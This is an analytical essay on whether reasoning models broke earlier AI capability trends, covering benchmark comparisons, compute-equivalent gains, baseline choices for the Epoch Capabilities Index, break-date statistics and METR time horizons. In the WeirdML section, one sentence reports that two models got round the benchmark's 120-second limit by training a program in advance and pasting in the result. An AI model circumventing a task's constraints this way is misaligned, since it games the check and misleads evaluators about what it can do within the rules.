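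A five-point gain may simply continue an earlier trend. On MATH, o1-preview scored nine points higher than GPT-4o and was still almost exactly on trend, because scores had already been rising that fast. Comparing a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart is more useful for ruling out a jump than for showing one. If the reasoning model does no better, reasoning training is unlikely to have caused a jump on that test.

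Reasoning models scored far above the trend for ordinary models on OTIS Mock AIME, but the two groups barely differed on GeoBench and a creative-writing benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, models see photographs from maps made by players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, and must give the country and coordinates. Each guess earns up to 5,000 points, falling exponentially with distance from the true location. Most models saw about 100 images per map, but some expensive ones saw as few as 20, so noise could hide a modest gain.

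A smaller trial in 2025 also found uneven progress. The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its own holiday photos. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, GPT-5 Thinking did worse than an older and smaller reasoning model, o4-mini at its high setting.

Epoch AI suggests that reasoning helps less when a task depends on images or when a program can't easily grade the answers. This is probably part of the reason, but there are exceptions. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing. GeoBench is also an exception, because a program can easily measure how far a guess is from the right place.

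### A ninefold gain in training compute

Epoch AI also estimated how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. It calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain and calculates it as follows:

1. Take one company's models and fit an S-curve relating their benchmark scores to the compute used to train them.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
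3. Divide that amount by the compute used to train the ordinary model.

If the curve is logistic and each tenfold increase in compute adds *β* log-odds units, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in log-odds / *β*)

Suppose *β* is 1.5 and a reasoning model scores 80% where its ordinary counterpart scored 50%. The gain is 1.39 log-odds units, equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 8. Epoch AI estimates that this factor is about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The factor is 1 on a test where reasoning brings no improvement.

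If companies had been using four times as much compute each year and nothing else had improved, a ninefold gain would equal 1.6 years of earlier progress. But training methods were also improving, so the true figure should be lower. On the GPQA Diamond trend line, the same gain equals 1.1 years.

Epoch AI describes several parts of the method as suspicious:

- **Longer answers.** The gain combines the effect of training with the effect of writing more before answering. For the Claude models, each seems to contribute about half. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two effects are hard to separate.
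- **Other improvements.** Newer ordinary models also benefit from better training methods. If the curve credits those improvements to compute, *β* is too high and the estimated gain from reasoning is too low.
- **Uncertain pairs.** Companies rarely disclose which model they started from. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, for example.
- **Few data points.** In the example above, changing *β* to 1 or 2 would change the answer to 24 or 5. Epoch AI couldn't fit a good curve at all for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models.

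Contamination could also affect the scores, so the ninefold figure is an unreliable measure of the exact improvement on GPQA Diamond, though it is still good evidence that the improvement was large.

### WeirdML's straight line

The second version of WeirdML has 17 machine-learning tasks, most of them secret. In one of the published tasks, each set of data has 512 points, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shapes from 1,000 examples. The program must finish within 120 seconds on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. A model gets five submissions and receives its accuracy and any error messages after each one, and its best score counts.

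WeirdML was the only one of the four measures in Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration for which a single straight line best predicted later results. Scores still roughly doubled, from about 43% for o1, according to Ihle, who created the benchmark, to 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

One possible explanation is that companies hadn't trained models for this setting, since recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with five blind submissions and no tools. In 2026, WeirdML gave two models coding software that let them explore the data and test programs before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points and reached 87.9%, while GPT-5.5 gained about 3 points and reached 88.3%, mostly because both did well more reliably. The usual setting therefore does lower models' scores. But the comparison included no older models, so it can't show whether progress would have accelerated with better tools.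 Both models also avoided the 120-second limit on several tasks by training a program in advance and pasting the result into their submission.

The other explanation is that the record is too short to show a break. It starts with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, little more than a year before o1-preview, because earlier models couldn't take in enough text to attempt the tasks. Epoch AI also made its first WeirdML forecasts from data up to January 2025, which already included the first reasoning models. A line fitted to those data could make a jump in September 2024 look like a steeper slope.

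*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the WeirdML results, says that o1-preview and later reasoning models "completely eclipsed" Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models had already improved significantly on GPT-4, so the results may follow a steep, straight trend with no break. The short record alone makes WeirdML inconclusive, whether or not its unusual setting also mattered.

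### Factual recall

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, is a test of short questions about obscure facts, such as where a particular person went to university. The table shows OpenAI's results, with each model's log-odds gain over GPT-4o in brackets. The GPQA Diamond gains are corrected for guessing.

| Model | Kind | SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Ordinary | 39.0% | 49.9% | 76.6% |
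| o1-preview | Reasoning | 42.4% (0.1) | 73.3% (1.3) | 85.5% (0.6) |
| o1 | Reasoning | 42.6% (0.1) | 75.7% (1.4) | 96.4% (2.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | Ordinary | 62.5% (1.0) | 69.5% (1.1) | 87.1% (0.7) |
| o3 | Reasoning | 49.4% (0.4) | 82.8% (1.9) | 97.8% (2.6) |

o1's gain on SimpleQA was about a tenth of its gain on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model, beat o3 on SimpleQA by 13 points. Among small models, o1-mini scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o mini on MATH but two points lower on SimpleQA.

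SimpleQA has no useful earlier trend. A line through the four record-setting models from March to August 2024 would put o1 about four months behind, but that line covers only five months. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* also notes that the original questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, which probably lowered the older scores and made the line too steep.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so their accuracy may understate what they could recall. In Epoch AI's older results, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI began telling models to guess in August 2026 and retired the older scores.

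In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 cleaned-up questions. o3 got 51.6% right and GPT-4.1 got 39.8%, and both attempted 99.3% of the questions, so refusals don't explain the difference. GPT-5 scored 50.9%, no better than o3.

Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model show that it does help with recall. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the cleaned-up questions from 20.6% to 27.9%, or 0.4 log-odds units. Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, still gave 26.2%, so extra computation seems to help even when the text is meaningless. Recalling related facts also helps. The model could name the tenth king of Nepal after listing the previous nine, but not when it had to answer directly.

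Reasoning can recover only what a model has already learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia context and then answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

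Ma and Hewitt (2026) conclude in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that training on mathematics and code hasn't taught models to reason as well as they could about facts. They found that models did 6.9% worse on average when forced to skip their reasoning, and 0.8% better when told to think step by step.

But the same training methods can have side effects. Atmakuru (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that rewarding correct final answers on knowledge questions also reinforces false statements made along the way. Models' recall of those falsehoods rose by 4.83% on average, compared with 0.17% for falsehoods that received no reward. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models invent answers more often than ordinary models when they lack the knowledge, although giving them more time to reason doesn't make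 this worse. On its PersonQA test, OpenAI found that o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for o1, but the rate of false answers also rose, from 16% to 33%.

### Writing

In September 2024, OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

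This is fairly direct evidence that the first reasoning model didn't write better, but it doesn't cover later ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) also points out that people in such comparisons often have to choose a winner even when both responses are bad. A preference for one model therefore doesn't show that its writing is good.

The creative-writing benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison ran until August 2025. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains that each model wrote 500 short stories, each with ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Seven language models, with no human judges, graded the stories from 0 to 10. Similar scores for reasoning and ordinary models could mean that the stories were equally good, or that the graders couldn't tell the difference. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". A newer version ranks models by comparing pairs of stories, so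 its ratings can't extend the old record into 2026.

### Are benchmarks a fair sample of tasks?

Benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers because they are cheap and easy to grade, and reinforcement learning needs such questions for the same reason. Benchmark collections therefore tend to contain the tasks on which reasoning models improve most, so the finding that about 90% of benchmarks improved may be weak evidence of improvement on work in general.

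Suppose reasoning helps with 95% of tasks that a program can check and 40% of other tasks. If nine-tenths of benchmarks use checkable tasks, about 90% of benchmarks will show a gain. In a job split equally between the two kinds of task, reasoning would help with about 68% of the tasks.

Checkable answers don't guarantee a large gain, however. Programs can grade SimpleQA, GeoBench and WeirdML, but none shows a clear break. The gain probably also depends on whether companies have trained the model on similar problems, and whether it can work out the answer in steps, as it can for an equation but not for a stranger's birthday.

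Epoch AI accepts the selection argument but still finds the range of improvements impressive, since many earlier training techniques helped with only a few kinds of task. It also chose its benchmarks partly for their relevance to AI progress or the economy. Gains limited to checkable tasks can still be very valuable, because those tasks include much of programming.

Progress can also spread to tasks that are harder to check. It spread from final-answer mathematics problems to olympiad proofs within about a year. But proofs are still easier to grade than stories, because experts can agree on a marking scheme.

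## How much does the verdict depend on the baseline and the fitted curve?

The choice of baseline greatly changes the size of the break but hardly affects its direction. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) alone, the first reasoning models were anywhere from a few weeks to more than three years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the rule used to set the baseline. Under nearly all of the rules, reasoning models were ahead and their lead grew over the following year.

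### One index, seven answers

The simplest calculation compares the two lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ordinary line. The ordinary line rises 6.4 points a year, so the gap equals about 0.7 years of progress.

The AI Impacts rule, applied to scores from the same data, gives almost three times as much:

1. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. That is 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year.
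2. On 12 September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, which is 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 3.0 points a year, this gain equals 2.2 years.
3. Subtracting the 0.2 years that had passed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves a lead of 2.0 years.

Fitting a line to frontier models, as for the individual benchmarks, gives an even larger lead. GPT-4 is the only record-setter from before 2024 in the September 2026 data, so the baseline can't stop in 2023. A line fitted to the five record-setters up to o1-preview rises by 2.3 points a year and puts o1-mini 3.2 years ahead. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from −1.5 to 6.1 points a year, so these five models are not enough to show that the index was rising.

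The answers also differ for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. By then the reasoning line had reached 150.1 and the extended ordinary line 138.4, a gap of 11.7 points, or 1.8 years. The bent line from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis gives a smaller lead. It rose 8.3 points a year before its bend and 15.5 points a year after. By August 2025, 1.33 years after the bend, it was 1.33 × (15.5 − 8.3) = 9.5 points above an extension of its old slope, or 1.1 years of progress at the earlier rate.

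The next table adds three versions of the endpoint rule. Two of them start from Gopher, a DeepMind language model from December 2021. The last column extends each earlier trend to August 2025. The rows for the bent line and the ordinary models compare fitted lines. The other rows use the actual scores of o1-mini and GPT-5.

| Earlier trend | Index data | Points a year | Years ahead, September 2024 | Years ahead, August 2025 |
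|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher to Gemini 1.5 Pro | December 2025 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2026 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gopher to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2025 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bent line, slope before April 2024 | December 2025 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Line through ordinary models to February 2025 | September 2026 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2026 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
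| Line through five record-setters before o1-preview | September 2026 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

The earlier rate varies fivefold and accounts for most of the spread. The lead grows in every row because the record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, faster than any of the earlier rates. The main exception is the December 2025 baseline that stops in 2023. It would remove the break, but it rests on models released too close together.

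### A strong start, then a flat year

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the baseline starts with GPT-4. A baseline that starts there begins with an exceptionally good model and the flat year that followed, so progress before reasoning models looks slow and any later gain looks large.

If the baseline starts at Claude 3 Opus instead, the rate almost quadruples and o1-mini's lead falls from 2.0 to 0.4 years. AI Impacts' method allows this choice. In its example, a trend is flat from 1900 to 1967 and then steep, and the researcher may calculate the rate from 1967 onwards. But the steep stretch here lasted only 112 days, far too short to establish a yearly rate.

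GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Moving it to the bottom of that range, with every other score unchanged, reduces the 2.0-year lead to 0.7 years. At the top of the range, the earlier rate is slightly negative, so the lead can't be calculated.

Starting the baseline in 2021 makes it less sensitive to GPT-4 because it adds a steep stretch before the flat one. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4. The longer baseline is still sensitive to other details. For example, o1-mini's lead falls from 0.4 years to 0.1 if we accept the doubtful date of May 2024 that the December 2025 data gives for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

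The verdict also depends on where the baseline ends. Half of the models in Epoch AI's line for ordinary models came out after o1-preview, and including them raises the fitted rate from 2.3 to 6.4 points a year. Including them is reasonable for measuring how much better reasoning models were than the alternative available at the time, but it is a poor way to judge how surprised a forecaster should have been in September 2024, since those models weren't out yet.

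The two sets of ECI data are different versions of the index. For the September 2026 version, Epoch AI recalculated most of the scores and left out models released before 2023. The effect on a single calculation is fairly small. For the same three models, the lead of 2.0 years becomes 1.7 with the December 2025 scores and 1.9 on Ho and colleagues' original scale. The difference between 1.8 and 1.1 years for August 2025 therefore probably comes more from the baseline period and the shape of the curve than from the new scores.

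The middle rows of the table are the most credible because they are based on either a longer history or more models. In these rows, reasoning models are about 0.4 to 0.7 years ahead in September 2024 and roughly one to two years ahead in August 2025. The leads of five and eight years are arithmetically correct, but they depend on the assumption that the slow pace of the year after GPT-4 would have continued indefinitely.

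### Which models should count?

Using only models that set a record leaves few data points. It also gives more weight to periods with many releases, since four small records in four months count for more than one large record in a year.

Epoch AI prepared the data for its April 2026 study in four ways. The first used models that set a record. The second used "named releases", the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best available score on every day, which keeps the trend flat between records, and the fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in all four, but the size of a lead can still change a lot.

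For example, a line through the best score on each day from GPT-4's release to o1-preview's rises by 2.6 points a year and puts o1-mini 2.9 years ahead, close to the 3.2 years from record-setters alone. A line through one plausible list of named releases (GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rises by 4.6 points a year, which cuts the lead to 1.6 years. Much of the change comes from Claude 2, which came out four months after GPT-4 and scored almost seven points lower, because a low score near the start of a baseline makes the line steeper.

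The choice of reasoning model also affects the result. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and the smaller o1-mini scored 0.9 points higher. Under the endpoint rule that starts at GPT-4, using o1-preview gives a lead of 1.7 years instead of 2.0.

### Choosing after seeing the data

Anyone who can choose the metric can nearly always find a jump. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one researcher's street, which jumped when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. It tried to exclude metrics like this, constructed to contain a discontinuity.

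Picking the most impressive of several sensible benchmarks causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose reasoning models are truly one year ahead on each of ten benchmarks, and each measured lead has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one year. The largest of the ten measured leads will be about 2.5 years on average. Someone who reports only that benchmark will therefore overstate the true lead by about a year and a half on average, even if every calculation is correct.

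Searching for the date of a break creates a similar risk. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses a common method called a Chow scan. The scan fits separate lines before and after each model release date that has at least three models on either side, then selects the date where the two lines improve most on the fit of a single line. An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher picked the date in advance. If a scan covered 13 dates and the tests were independent, there would be a 49% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

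*TasteVal* found a break in the trend on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. To account for uncertainty about that date, it chose the date again in each random redraw of the data. Holding the date fixed gives an interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months for the doubling time after the break, which is too narrow because it treats the date as known.

A break date taken from an outside event, such as the release of o1-preview, doesn't require a search, but it can still be chosen with hindsight. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They deliberately picked the moment when reasoning models arrived, a choice they call "in some sense maximally pessimistic". A forecast that started six months later would have had data from some reasoning models.

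In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI decided in advance to judge each curve mainly on its predictions for the following six months. This prevents researchers from trying several forecasting periods and reporting the one that favours their preferred curve, though it doesn't remove all hindsight.

### Why does the bend come before o1-preview?

Both Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis date the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. Taken literally, this would mean reasoning models didn't cause it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date is 17 months wide, but all of it falls before o1-preview, so random error alone isn't a good explanation for the early date.

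One explanation is that a bent line can't represent a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the old and new lines meet before the jump, by

jump / (new slope − old slope)

For the two lines in the September 2026 analysis, the shift is 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years. The 90% interval doesn't correct for this shift, because Epoch AI calculated the interval with the same kind of bent line.

A second explanation is that progress sped up gradually, without a sudden break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) studies the equivalent problem in climate science. It proves that if a trend steepens continuously, a break test with enough data will still report a break. The date the test gives need not correspond to any event.

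If a trend accelerates at a constant rate and the data points are evenly spaced, the best-fitting bend is exactly in the middle of the data, wherever the data start and end. The December 2025 analysis covers record-setters from December 2021 to November 2025. The middle of that period is late November 2023, and the middle one of the 17 record-setters is dated May 2024. Gradual acceleration would therefore produce a bend at about the same time as the one in April 2024.

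As the record gets longer, a real break should keep its date, while an artificial bend caused by steady acceleration should move towards the new middle. The September 2026 data contain 18 record-setting models from March 2023 to June 2026, a period whose middle is October 2024. But the best-fitting bend comes before Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which counts against steady acceleration as the whole explanation. The bend can't be dated reliably, because only GPT-4 comes before it and any date between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well.

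Vera-Valdés recommends testing directly for curvature instead of looking for a break. One of the tests fits

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct* ln *t*

and asks whether *c* is above zero, which would mean that the trend is steepening. Epoch AI included the same curve among the eight it compared in April 2026. On temperatures from 1970 to 2025, this test finds acceleration in all five major datasets. The date at which the acceleration becomes detectable is less certain. After a correction for testing 432 overlapping periods, it is mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third, while the other two don't yet show it. Climate researchers have monthly data for more than half a century and still can't agree on a date. With 17 or 18 record-setting models, it would be surprising if AI researchers could.

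The third possibility is that something really changed before o1-preview. In METR's original results, the time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. o1-preview raised it only to 22.2 minutes, so the larger step came from an ordinary model. The growing use of reinforcement learning around this time may have improved ordinary models before any company released a reasoning model.

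However, this step happened in a range where the time horizon is hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

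This weakens the evidence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it doesn't overturn METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the time horizons from the straight-line method, so METR's chart may be a decent measure of ability even where its values in minutes are wrong.

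The explanations can all be partly true. A jump in September 2024 and a real improvement in ordinary models that summer would each pull the bend earlier, so its date is weak evidence about the cause. Comparing the models directly is more informative, since ordinary models released in the months after o1-mini still scored below it.

### Is the trend really a series of S-curves?

All of the leads above assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. If it was about to flatten, the leads understate what reasoning training added. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that progress in ordinary language models was slowing and that reasoning started a second wave, which kept the overall trend going. They expect the second wave to slow as well.

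Their model of METR's time horizon is

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for ordinary models. Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because reasoning training works only if the underlying model is already good. A product of S-curves can look exponential for years, as one curve rises while another slows. They prove that in a simplified version with several evenly spaced S-curves, growth is exponential at first, slows as each curve passes its midpoint, and stops after the last one.

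They fitted the model to 15 record-setting systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The base curve's midpoint fell on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. The model's typical error was 14 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential curve.

This is weak evidence for the new model. It has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on data used to fit them. Measuring errors in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the latest systems. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, counts about 360 times as much as a 10% error on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats those two errors equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their model as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

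They also fitted a single S-curve, which had a typical error of only 5 minutes. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so this fit implied that horizons would never go much above 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, two months before the paper, though with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the lower bound is more than twice the S-curve's ceiling.

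The two-part model is harder to rule out. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential forecast until about July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish the two well. Both forecasts now look too low. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, it would have been about 3.6 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, a third or less of what METR measured. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but for recent models the new tasks raised the estimates by at most 55%. A faster exponential fits these results better than either forecast.

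Ge and colleagues could respond by raising the ceiling and moving the midpoint later. This flexibility is the main weakness of S-curve forecasts. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

Suppose the horizon follows an S-curve and doubles every 100 days at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling it still doubles every 111 days, a difference too small to detect given the noise in METR's estimates. At half the ceiling the doubling time is 200 days, which is much easier to notice. METR rejects the S-curve partly because, before growth visibly slows, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

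The most useful data would be time horizons for models released after July 2026, but METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated and says that much longer tasks are needed. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether a plateau came from the models or the test. The best ECI scores were still close to their straight line in August 2026, which gives little support for a plateau so far.

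Testers could also check the two-part model without longer tasks, because it predicts the base and reasoning curves separately and some models can run with reasoning switched off. If Ge and colleagues are right, the growth of horizons measured without reasoning should have kept slowing since late 2024, even as the same models improved quickly with reasoning switched on. If those horizons are still growing exponentially, the base curve is wrong, and so is the claim that reasoning was needed to keep the trend going.
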